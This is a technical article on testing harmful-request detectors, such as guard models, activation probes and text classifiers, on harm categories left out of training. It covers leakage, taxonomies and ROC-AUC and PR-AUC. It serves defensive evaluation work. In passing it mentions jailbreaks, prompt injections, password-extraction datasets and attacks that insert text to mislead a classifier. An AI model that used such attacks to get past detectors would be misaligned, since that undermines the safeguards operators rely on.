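# Testing harmful-request detectors on harm categories left out of training

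## What a harmful-request detector does and what a held-out category tests

A harmful-request detector is a program that takes the text a user sends to a language model and returns a score or verdict on how harmful the request is. Companies that run chat assistants use these detectors so that the system can refuse requests for things like malware or a fraud scheme. Developers usually test a detector on prompts they set aside at random from the collection they trained it on. A held-out-category test is stricter because the tester removes every prompt about one kind of harm, such as self-harm or malware, from everything used to build the detector, and then measures how many prompts of that kind the finished detector flags.

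*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which collects misuse requests for testing attacks on language models, includes a request for a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. A detector gives this prompt a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold that its operator chose beforehand. If the score reaches the threshold, the system flags the prompt and refuses; otherwise, the language model answers it. This first check uses only the request, but in the usual arrangement, described in *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the detector then examines the model's reply, and the system blocks the reply if it is harmful.

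### The kinds of detector

A text classifier uses only the words of the prompt. The simplest kind, TF-IDF with logistic regression, counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and adds up how strongly each was associated with harm in the training data. A more elaborate kind first converts the prompt into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests both kinds and the three other kinds of detector on the same prompts.

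A guard model is a language model retrained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model takes the list of harms and the conversation as input, and its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word is the score. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model.

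An activation probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, trained on numbers that the chat model already computes. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long vector of these numbers, called activations. The probe takes very little extra computation and finishes before the model writes the first word of its reply. The position where the activations are taken matters. Mishra and colleagues took them at the end of the user's text and again just before the reply begins, and found that the later ones mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

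A chat model with safety training already declines some requests and answers others, so a tester can also use it as a detector by counting each refusal as a flag. This method gives no score and so no threshold to adjust, and the tester has to decide what counts as a refusal. Mishra and colleagues searched each reply for phrases from a fixed list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each reply by what it provided, since some replies open with a refusal and then supply the material. Sixteen models complied fully with 17% of their harmful prompts and partly with another 4%. The tester has to decide whether to count that 4% as caught or missed.

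### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 labelled prompts through a detector at one threshold and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All prompts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

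Unlike the true and false positive rates, precision depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, 10,000 prompts would contain 100 harmful and 9,900 benign ones. The same detector at the same threshold would flag 80 of the harmful prompts and 495 of the benign ones, so its precision would fall to 14%.

The pair of rates at one threshold, here 80% and 5%, is the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. A scoring detector has a range of operating points, which measures such as ROC-AUC summarise, while the model's own refusal has only one.

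A tester can calculate the detection rate for one kind of harm by counting only the harmful prompts of that kind. Benign prompts don't belong to any harm category, so the tester can break down the false-alarm rate in the same way only if somebody writes benign prompts on the same topics.

### Harm categories

The categories come from a taxonomy, a list that divides harmful requests into kinds. The JailbreakBench taxonomy has ten categories: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual and adult content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. Chao and colleagues chose them with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Each category has ten harmful requests, and each of these is paired with a benign request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity for personal gain is paired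 with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations.

Meta's later guard model, Llama Guard 3, has fourteen categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, thirteen of them follow a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for code interpreter abuse. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) lists all fourteen: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse.

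These lists divide harmful requests differently, so what a held-out category covers depends on the list. JailbreakBench separates hacking from fraud. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) gives Meta's definition of non-violent crimes, which includes both, along with theft, drug offences and labour trafficking. Holding out JailbreakBench's "malware and hacking" leaves every fraud prompt in training, so it is probably an easier test for the detector than holding out Meta's "non-violent crimes", which removes both fraud and hacking.

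Categories also overlap. JailbreakBench files the phishing email under privacy, so a test that holds out fraud and deception would leave a clear request for deception in the training data. The CatQA taxonomy, which *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses, has eleven categories with five subcategories each, and it lists weapons under illegal activity and weapon making under physical harm. Some taxonomies have tie-breaking rules. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), for example, assigns any crime involving violence to violent crimes, and a non-violent crime with a sexual component to sex-related crimes. Such rules determine which label a prompt gets, but two prompts with different labels can still ask for nearly the same thing.

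Harm taxonomies also gain new categories. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) uses JailbreakBench's ten categories and adds an eleventh for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that adds a category to its policy may not have labelled examples of it yet, so it needs to know what its existing detector will do with requests in that category.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

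Papers on detectors often report results on "unseen" or "out-of-distribution" prompts. These terms cover at least four situations, each relevant to a different concern about deployment.

| What is new in the test | What training may still contain | Question about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Prompts from the same sources, with the same harms and attacks | Will the detector work on more traffic like the traffic already collected? |
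| The dataset | The same harms and attacks, from other sources | Will it work on prompts from a source nobody sampled, such as a new product? |
| The attack family | The same harms, delivered in other ways | Will it catch a familiar harm in an unfamiliar wrapping? |
| The harm category | Other harms, delivered in the same ways | Will it catch a kind of harm for which nobody gave it examples? |

A random split tests a detector on new prompts. Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of their 13,997 labelled prompts to training and the rest to evaluation. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, so about 67 of those would have been in the training set and 22 in the evaluation set. Results on those 22 measure how well the model handles new wordings of a harm it has already seen examples of.

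A new dataset is a harder test, because prompts from one source share formatting, length and phrasing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled a collection that included six entirely malicious datasets and five entirely benign ones. For those eleven, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. Fomin therefore trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, and scores fell well below those from ordinary cross-validation. However, the remaining datasets may still cover the same harms. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, and leaving one out of training does not remove malware requests if the other also has them.

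The harm category and the dataset can also change together. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) simulates a new harmful category by removing a dataset of toxic text from training, with spam and negative sentiment as the known categories. Toxicity is then new to the detector, but so are the dataset's other features, and a poor result could come from either.

An attack family is a way of delivering a malicious prompt. Somebody who wants malware can ask for it outright, put the request in a role-play, or hide an instruction in an email that an AI agent will process. Fomin distinguishes harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden system information. Fomin's "leave-one-category-out" test holds out categories of attack, so it doesn't test detectors on a new harm category such as fraud or self-harm.

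As an example of a new harm category, Zheng and colleagues describe someone asking how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard model trained on violence and illegal tactics, but not intellectual property, would classify the request as safe. They propose letting the operator add copyright violations to the list of policies in the guard model's input. The model then has a written description of the category but no training examples of it. Testing with the description measures whether a definition can replace labelled examples, while testing without it measures how the model handles a harm nobody anticipated. A report on a guard model should state which test was run.

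"Unseen" also means only that the category is missing from the detector's own labelled data. If the held-out category is malware, the pre-training text of the language model underneath a guard model or probe almost certainly included some, and the model's safety training may have included refusing requests for it. An outside tester who uses a chat model's refusals as a detector usually cannot hold out a category at all, because the developer chose the safety training data and rarely publishes it.

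### Why a random split cannot test a new category

If every harmful prompt in a training set is about malware, fraud or self-harm, and every benign prompt is about cooking or homework, two different rules fit the data perfectly. One rule flags any prompt about malware, fraud or self-harm, and the other flags any prompt that asks for help in hurting someone. A random split produces a test set with the same topics and the same pattern of labels, so both rules score perfectly on it and the tester cannot tell which one the detector has learned.

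When malware is left out of training, the topic rule misses malware prompts, but the rule about hurting people still flags them. Real detectors fall somewhere between the two, and the drop in detection on the omitted category gives an idea of how much a detector relied on training examples of that topic.

Benign twins in the test set expose the topic rule through false alarms, even under a random split, because the rule would flag the harmless question about misused donations together with the fake-charity request. However, they do not replace holding out a category. A detector with twins in its training data could learn, topic by topic, what separates a harmful request from a harmless one, such as "write" against "explain" for malware, perhaps. Leaving a category out of training is still necessary to test whether any of that carries over to a topic with no examples.

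### The origin in leave-one-domain-out testing

This problem arose with images long before it arose with prompts. A system trained on one hospital's scans may fail on another's, and testing it on a random split of the first hospital's scans won't reveal the failure. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals. In a random split, the weights are the same in training and testing. In what the paper calls subpopulation shift, the weights differ, but every test domain makes up some share of the training data. In domain generalization, every test domain has a training weight of zero. A held-out-category test is a case of domain generalization in which the domains are harm categories.

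The parallel is imperfect. Each hospital in their tumour dataset contributes both tumours and healthy tissue, so knowing the hospital is little help in predicting the right label. But every prompt in a harm category such as "malware" is harmful, so the category determines the label. A closer parallel is BREEDS, which Koh and colleagues also mention. It is a set of image tests in which training and test data contain different subclasses of the same classes.

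Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, applied the procedure to seven image datasets, each time hiding one domain and training on the rest. Their paper uses "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" for something different, a way of choosing a model's settings by holding out each training domain in turn while the test domain stays hidden. They worried mainly that researchers might choose those settings by looking at results on the hidden domain, and they rejected this as a valid way to run a benchmark. Detector developers could make the same mistake, and they could also make it when setting the threshold. A developer who keeps malware out of training but uses malware prompts to set the threshold has still used the category.

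## How a held-out-category test is built

The tester runs a held-out-category test as a loop, training a new detector for each category in turn.

### The procedure

Each prompt x needs two labels. One marks it as harmful or benign. The other, L(x), is the set of harm categories it touches, which usually has one member and sometimes two. Benign prompts get categories as well, so a harmless question about misused donations has the same category as a request to plan a fake charity. For each category k, the tester then works through four steps:

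1. Put every prompt that touches k into a test set, E(k), and every other prompt into a training set, T(k).
2. Choose the detector's settings using T(k) alone. For a probe, these include the layer that supplies the activations and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. The tester removes each remaining category j in turn, trains on the rest with each candidate setting, measures performance on j, and keeps the setting with the best average.
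3. Train the detector on the whole of T(k) with that setting. If the test is to report detection and false-alarm rates, choose the threshold from T(k) too.
4. Score the harmful and benign prompts in E(k) and calculate the measure of interest.

In notation, let f[T, s] be the detector trained on the prompts T with setting s, and let M(f, E) be a measure such as ROC-AUC, calculated for detector f on the prompts E. Then:

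E(k) = {x : k ∈ L(x)}

T(k) = {x : k ∉ L(x)}

ŝ(k) = the setting s with the highest average, over all j ≠ k, of M( f[T(k) ∩ T(j), s], T(k) ∩ E(j) )

R(k) = M( f[T(k), ŝ(k)], E(k) )

The set T(k) ∩ T(j) contains the prompts that fall in neither category, and R(k) is the result for category k. Fomin gives a formula with the same form as the last line, but it uses whole datasets instead of categories and has no separate step for choosing settings.

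Anything else the tester calculates from data belongs inside the loop. A TF-IDF classifier weights words partly by how rare they are, and a probe usually rescales each activation by its mean and spread. Calculating these statistics once, over all the prompts, lets the held-out category influence the detector, if only slightly.

No company would deploy the detector used to compute R(k), because a company would train its product on every category it had. The results are estimates of how well a detector built the same way would handle a category missing from its training data.

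### A worked example: JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, ten in each of ten categories, and a benign twin for each. When the tester holds out the malware and hacking category, the training set has the 90 harmful and 90 benign prompts from the other nine categories, and the test set has the ten held-out harmful prompts and their twins. To choose the detector's settings, the tester removes each of the nine remaining categories in turn, trains on the 80 harmful and 80 benign prompts from the other eight, and scores the detector on the ten harmful and ten benign prompts removed.

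A probe with four candidate layers and five regularisation strengths has 20 possible settings. One fold, meaning one pass through the loop, therefore takes 180 trial fits and one final fit, and all ten folds take 1,810 fits. This takes little compute for logistic regression on so few prompts. Fine-tuning a guard model that many times would be impractical, so the tester would normally fix its settings beforehand and train it ten times, once per fold.

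At the end, each of the 200 prompts has one score, from a detector trained without that prompt's category. The scores come from ten different detectors, so pooling them into a single figure needs care. The folds are also small, so the result for one malware prompt changes the malware fold's detection rate by ten percentage points, and that fold's ROC-AUC is based on only 100 pairs of prompts.

A poor result on malware might only mean that 180 prompts are too few to train a detector. The tester can check this with an ordinary split of the same size, in which each fold's test set gets one harmful prompt and its twin from every category. The detector still trains on 90 harmful prompts and their twins and is tested on the other 10 pairs, but nine of the ten malware pairs are now in the training set. Both designs test on the same 200 prompts and use training sets of the same size, so a gap between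 their results mostly reflects the missing category.

Balanced splits like this are common. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used one in *The Safety Operator* while tuning the wording of a safety instruction for a chat model. They judged JailbreakBench's 100 pairs too few to divide three ways, so they used a language model to expand the dataset to 300, then split it into three sets of 100 with matching difficulty and matching proportions of each harm category. This split suits their question of how a tuned instruction performs on more requests of the same kinds. It gives no evidence about a new kind, because every category is in all three sets.

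### Why the benign prompts must be split too

When a harm category is held out, the benign twins of its harmful prompts need to be held out too. Suppose a tester removes the fake-charity request and the rest of its category from training but leaves their benign twins in. Training now contains ten prompts on the held-out topics, all labeled "benign". The word "charitable" would appear only in a benign prompt, so a TF-IDF classifier would count it as evidence that a request is harmless. The topic would no longer be new to the detector, and the training data would bias it toward labeling the held-out harmful prompts benign.

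Keeping the harmful prompts' benign twins in training can lower the detection rate on the held-out category. If the same twins also serve as test controls, the false-alarm rate falls too, because the detector has already trained on those exact prompts with their correct labels. Scores then fall for both harmful and benign prompts, so ROC-AUC could rise or fall. Testers can't correct for this afterwards, so they have to remove the twins from training along with the harmful prompts.

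Leaving some benign prompts on the topic in training can be realistic. A company that adds a category for chemical weapons probably already has plenty of harmless chemistry questions in its logs and will train its next detector on them. A tester can imitate this by keeping one set of benign chemistry prompts in training and a separate set for testing. This measures something different from the strict test, so a tester who runs both should report the results separately.

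Benign prompts on unrelated topics, such as recipes, don't belong to any harm category. The tester can divide them at random into as many parts as there are categories and leave one part out of training in each fold to serve as extra controls.

A fold also needs benign prompts for its results to mean much. With only harmful prompts, the tester can calculate a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate or a ROC-AUC, which compares harmful prompts with benign ones. Many of Fomin's folds can't produce a ROC-AUC because their datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so Fomin had to pool scores from different folds to get one. For AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, an accuracy of 90.8% is a detection rate. For a collection of Enron emails, all benign, an accuracy of 82.6% means a false-alarm rate of 17.4%.

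### Prompts that belong to two categories

Because categories overlap, giving each prompt a single label can leave examples of the held-out category in training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give the example of a request for malware that steals personal data, which concerns both malware and privacy. They studied whether the weights a language model relies on to produce one kind of harmful reply also matter for another kind. For each pair of categories, they removed the prompts that spanned both.

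*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers screened training prompts for content from the held-out category. They trained a chat model to respond safely to harassment requests, then tested whether it would also refuse requests involving chemical and biological harm. Before training, they had two language models, Claude and Gemini, independently check 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content. They removed the two prompts that were flagged and used 500 of the rest for training. They repeated the check on 700 prompts about illegal acts, looking for misinformation, and found none.

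Those counts are low partly because Del Pinal and colleagues chose categories that were far apart in meaning. A check of fraud prompts for disinformation would probably flag many more. Their conclusion that the screening guarantees a clean training set is too strong, because two language models can miss the same prompt. The check they describe also covers only the harmful prompts, but in a test of a detector, benign prompts need the same check for the reasons above.

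Giving each prompt x a set of labels L(x) makes this cleaning part of the procedure. A careful labeller would file JailbreakBench's phishing request under fraud as well as privacy. A tester who holds out fraud would then also remove the phishing request and its benign twin from training, leaving 89 harmful and 89 benign prompts.

In the reverse case, which is easier to miss, the tester holds out privacy. The phishing request is then in the test set, and the detector may flag it because the training set still contains other fraud prompts. A strict tester would report results with and without test prompts that also fit a training category. Removing even one or two prompts from a test set of ten noticeably changes the results, which is a good reason to start with more.

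### Near-duplicates, rewrites and shared sources

A collection can contain several slightly different copies of the same request. If their category labels differ, by mistake or otherwise, holding out a category removes some copies and leaves others. To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues sorted their prompts into what they call leak groups. A group contains a harmful prompt and a harmless one that differs only slightly from it, a prompt and its rewrites, or prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. They assigned each whole group to training or testing using a hash, a fixed calculation that always gives the same group the same assignment. Their software also checked that no group was split between the two.

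Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets together. Suppose the items are words, and two prompts each have ten distinct words. If they differ in one word, they share nine out of eleven, a similarity of 0.82, and go into the same group. If they differ in two, they share eight out of twelve, a similarity of 0.67, and the rule does not group them. It would also miss most real paraphrases, including the slang and misspelled versions that Mishra and colleagues used as test prompts. To group those, the tester needs a record of which original each rewrite came from.

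In a held-out-category test, a prompt's category decides whether it goes into training or test, so the tester can't use a hash to assign it. A simple alternative is to give every prompt in a leak group all the categories found in that group. The first step of the procedure then removes the whole group from training if any member belongs to the held-out category. Sharing categories this way also keeps each benign twin with its harmful partner.

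Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates of a prompt in another dataset. All the duplicates were benign, mostly stock instructions and email headers. When a held-out dataset shares a prompt with another benign dataset, that prompt stays in the training data, so some of the false-alarm rates in Fomin's held-out tests are probably a little too low. Consistent with this, Fomin concludes that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between cross-validation and held-out results.

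Datasets can also share a source without sharing prompts. Two of Fomin's datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to make a chat model reveal a secret password. Both use the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text). Training on one and testing on the other would have made the test too easy, so Fomin merged them and held them out together.

Shared sources are a bigger problem when the tester holds out categories, because the training prompts usually come from the same datasets as the test prompts. A detector that recognises only a benchmark's style can then flag the benchmark's held-out malware prompts and appear to detect a new kind of harm. Fomin's classifiers identified which dataset a prompt came from using a language model's activations alone, with 89% accuracy, or 97% with a different encoding of the activations.

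Taking benign controls from the same source as the harmful prompts, as JailbreakBench does, removes most of this shortcut. A stricter remedy is to hold out both the category and the source. For example, a detector tested on HarmBench's malware prompts would be trained without any malware prompts or any HarmBench prompts. Mishra and colleagues built one of their test sets only from sources that supplied no training prompts, which meets the source part of this rule. Fomin suggests training a classifier to guess each prompt's source and treating high accuracy as a warning.

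The language model underneath a detector may have already learned about the held-out category during safety training. Del Pinal and colleagues avoided this by starting from a pre-trained model that they had tuned only to be helpful. More than 90% of its replies to harmful test prompts were unsafe, so it had little tendency to refuse. A tester could build a probe on a model like this, though the model's pre-training text would still include the category.

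### Choosing settings without the held-out category

Even when the training data excludes the held-out category, that category can still influence the detector if the tester uses results on it to choose settings. In a comparison of several language models, Fomin chose the layer for each model by its average accuracy on the held-out datasets, then reported results on those same datasets. The choice of settings matters, since seven combinations of layer and prompt position on Llama 3.1 8B gave averages between 71.6% and 82.3%. Choosing the layer this way makes the held-out results look slightly too good, but Fomin's main finding still holds because even these inflated results are much worse than the cross-validation results.

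The distortion would be larger if a tester chose settings separately for each test set. At the final layer of the same model, taking the activations just before the reply instead of at the end of the user's text raises detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%. On a set of emails with hidden malicious instructions, the same change lowers detection from 71.4% to 29.1%. Picking the better position for each test set would give 65.0% and 71.4%, but neither position achieves both.

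Mishra and colleagues chose the layer and the strength of regularisation by five-fold cross-validation inside the training data, which keeps the test prompts out of the decision. However, with small training sets the folds were too easy to help much. With 100 examples of each class, every strength of regularisation had a ROC-AUC of about 1, so the team needed tie-breaking rules to choose one. Removing a whole category in each inner fold, as in the procedure above, should make the folds harder and so better at separating good settings from bad. It also selects settings by their performance on a missing category, which is what the test measures.

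The choice of score can also overfit, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ranked but Not Stopped*. They studied language models that sort news articles by topic, and attackers who add text to an article to make the model pick the wrong topic. The two possible warning signs were the model's confidence in its chosen topic and the disagreement between that confidence and its answer to a yes-or-no question about the same topic. Either could count as suspicious when high or when low, which made four candidate scores. The researchers chose the best candidate using four families of attack text, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each family on five systems.

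Twenty-four cases had enough successful attacks to run the comparison. The method chose low confidence, the obvious default, in 14 of them and a different score in the other ten. In those ten, the chosen score was never clearly better than low confidence on the fifth family (the 95% interval for the difference in ROC-AUC never lay entirely above zero), and in four it was clearly worse (the interval lay entirely below zero). Some of the ten cases were very small, one with only ten successful attacks on six articles, so the experiment can't rule out modest benefits. It does show that a score can look best on four families and be clearly worse than the default on another.

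Yao and colleagues kept the fifth family out of the choice, so their experiment has no leak. If they had chosen the best of the four candidates on the same attacks they used for testing, all four clear losses to low confidence would have disappeared from the results. Low confidence was one of the candidates, so the chosen candidate could never have scored below it. A tester who tries several layers on the held-out malware prompts and reports the best also hides losses that a layer chosen beforehand could have shown. These were attacks on a topic classifier, so the size of the losses is not evidence about harm categories, but the reasoning applies to any held-out test.

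### One category out, several out, or only one in

The procedure so far removes one category at a time. A tester can also remove several at once, or train on a single category and test on the others. On JailbreakBench, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Detectors to train, with fixed settings | Harmful prompts in training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category out | 10 | 90 | What happens when a detector with broad training meets one new kind of harm? |
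| Three categories out, every combination | 120 | 70 | How much does detection depend on related categories? |
| One category in | 10, giving 90 pairs of categories | 10 | Which kinds of harm help a detector recognise which others? |

Removing one category most closely matches the case of a company that adds a single item to its policy. It is also the easiest version of the test, because the categories most similar to the held-out one stay in training. A detector may do well on held-out fraud, for example, because it was trained on prompts about economic harm and disinformation. A good result doesn't show which of the other nine categories helped, or that the detector would handle a harm unlike all ten.

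Removing related categories together directly tests whether training on one helps the detector catch the other. If the tester removes malware alone, then malware and privacy together, and scores the same ten malware prompts both times, the drop in detection estimates how much the privacy prompts contributed. Some of the drop may come from having fewer training prompts, so a third run should remove malware and ten random pairs from the other categories. A few groups of related categories are enough, so the tester doesn't need to try all 120 combinations of three. Fomin ran a similar test on datasets of direct harmful requests. Detection fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing from training instead of just one. Those datasets share many kinds of harm, so the drop shows only that related data can raise a held-out score.

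Training on one category and testing on another gives the most detail because it produces a separate result for each pair in each direction. For example, training on malware might help with privacy more than training on privacy helps with malware. Orgad and colleagues report a grid of these results for their weights, and Del Pinal and colleagues tested two pairs. Both found considerable carry-over between kinds of harm, but they measured how a chat model replies and did not test a detector.

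Low scores in this design are hard to interpret because the detector is trained on only ten harmful prompts and, without benign twins, may learn only their topic. Del Pinal and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data by giving every model 500 safety examples, either all from one category or spread across many. A detector study could do the same, so that a weak result reflects the narrowness of the training data and not its size. The result would still be weak evidence about deployed detectors, which usually train on many categories at once.

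## ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and bootstrap intervals

The procedure for a held-out-category test doesn't specify the measure M. A detection rate needs a threshold, and someone comparing detectors often hasn't set one yet. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC don't need one because they summarise performance over every threshold. Both depend on how a detector ranks its test prompts, but PR-AUC also depends on the proportion of them that are harmful. On a fold with only ten harmful prompts, chance alone can change either figure substantially, so each needs an interval.

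### ROC-AUC as a count of correctly ordered pairs

Suppose a tester holds out malware and hacking, and the detector gives eight prompts from that category these (invented) scores:

| Score | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Write ransomware to lock a company's files | Harmful |
| 0.90 | Explain how ransomware locks files | Benign |
| 0.80 | Write a program that steals a colleague's passwords | Harmful |
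| 0.70 | Get into a neighbour's wi-fi | Harmful |
| 0.60 | Check whether my own wi-fi is secure | Benign |
| 0.40 | Knock a rival's online shop offline | Harmful |
| 0.30 | Keep my online shop running on busy days | Benign |
| 0.10 | Choose a strong password | Benign |

Four harmful and four benign prompts make 16 pairs. The harmful prompt at 0.95 outranks all four benign ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 outrank three each, and the one at 0.40 outranks two. That makes 12 correctly ordered pairs out of 16, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. With m harmful prompts scoring s₁ to sₘ and n benign prompts scoring t₁ to tₙ, the general formula is:

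ROC-AUC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(sᵢ, tⱼ)

Here c is 1 if the harmful prompt scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 if the benign prompt scores higher.

ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. On this list, each harmful prompt that the threshold passes raises the curve by a quarter, and each benign prompt moves it a quarter to the right. At the four rightward steps, the curve's height is the share of harmful prompts found so far, which is 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1. Each step is a quarter wide, so the area is the average of these heights, 0.75. This matches the earlier answer because it counts the same pairs, one benign prompt at a time. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that the area equals the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test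 whether one group tends to score higher than another.

Tied scores matter for detectors that give only a verdict, such as a chat model whose refusals count as flags. Such a detector has only two possible scores, so its ROC-AUC is ½ + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. With 80% detection and 5% false alarms, that is 0.875.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmful prompt in a held-out category scores 0.3 and every benign one scores 0.1, the ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful prompts. This can easily happen with a category missing from training, because the detector may rank its prompts above benign ones but score them all lower than the harms it was trained on.

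### PR-AUC as average precision

A precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against the detection rate. Average precision is the usual way to calculate the area under it. The tester goes down the ranked list, stops at each harmful prompt, and calculates the share of prompts down to that point that are harmful. On the list above, the four shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.77.

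PR-AUC = (1 / m) × Σᵢ (precision with the threshold at sᵢ)

Some programs instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.73 for the same eight prompts. The difference can be large when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich describe a classifier with one known point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, on data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031 because precision drops sharply almost as soon as the classifier starts flagging more. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" also has a single point, so its PR-AUC means little unless the tester explains how they calculated it.

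### Precision and the share of harmful prompts

Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

For the detector in the earlier example, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, this gives:

| Harmful share of prompts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

To get back to 94% precision when 1% of prompts are harmful, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05% while still catching 80% of the harmful prompts.

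PR-AUC is an average of precisions, so it also changes with π. If the tester includes each benign prompt in the eight-prompt list ten times instead of once, the ROC-AUC stays at 0.75 but the PR-AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.39. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector that scores prompts at random has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 on any test set, but its expected PR-AUC is the share of positives. That share is 0.5 when half the prompts are harmful and 0.09 when there are ten benign prompts for each harmful one.

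PR-AUCs from folds with different harmful shares are therefore not comparable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on a chat model's activations to tell ten kinds of harm apart. All 982 test prompts were harmful, so the negatives for each category were the prompts about other harms. Weapons had a higher ROC-AUC than violence (0.918 against 0.904) but a lower PR-AUC (0.700 against 0.766). Only 62 prompts concerned weapons, while 175 concerned violence, so random guessing would have had a PR-AUC of about 0.06 for weapons and 0.18 for violence. PR-AUC doesn't depend only on a category's share, though, since suicide and self-harm had just 38 prompts and a PR-AUC of 0.916.

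A change in the share of harmful cases can also look like a change in the detector. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) used a TF-IDF classifier to spot harmful replies to JailbreakBench prompts. Its PR-AUC was 0.180 on replies from DistilGPT-2, a small model with little safety training, and 0.051 on replies from Gemma, a safer model. They conclude that detection becomes much harder as models become safer, but most of the fall probably reflects the smaller share of harmful replies. There were 16 harmful cases from DistilGPT-2 and only four from Gemma, about 2% of its total. If both test sets had about 200 cases, each PR-AUC was between two and three times what guessing would score. The ROC-AUCs were also close, at 0.702 and 0.670.

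A large share of harmful examples can give even a poor detector a high PR-AUC. *AERIC* (2026) describes a small monitor that scores a chat model's reply as the model writes it, and compares it with existing guard models on 550 examples of good and bad advice. One guard, ShieldGemma, had a PR-AUC of 0.77 but a ROC-AUC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Harmful examples must be a clear majority of this benchmark, although the paper calls it balanced. If only half the examples were harmful, a detector with that ROC-AUC could not have a PR-AUC above about 0.62.

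A tester can make folds comparable by using the same value of π for all of them in the formula, along with the detection and false-alarm rates at each harmful prompt. For the eight-prompt list, setting π to 1% gives a PR-AUC of 0.27. Almost all of that comes from the top-ranked harmful prompt, where precision is 1 only because none of the four benign prompts scored higher. Estimating precision at a realistic share of harmful prompts requires many more benign prompts.

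### The dispute over rare harms

Harmful requests are probably a small part of most chat traffic, and many researchers believe PR-AUC is the better measure when positives are rare. They most often cite Davis and Goadrich. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false-alarm rate, so a ROC curve can look nearly perfect. Precision falls sharply because it compares false alarms with correct detections.

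Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's on the same test set, its PR curve is never below the other's either, and vice versa. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can therefore rank two detectors differently only if their curves cross. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038. The first detector puts over half the positives near the top of its list but does badly on the rest. The second has a better ranking overall but mixes its positives with many negatives, even at the top of its list.

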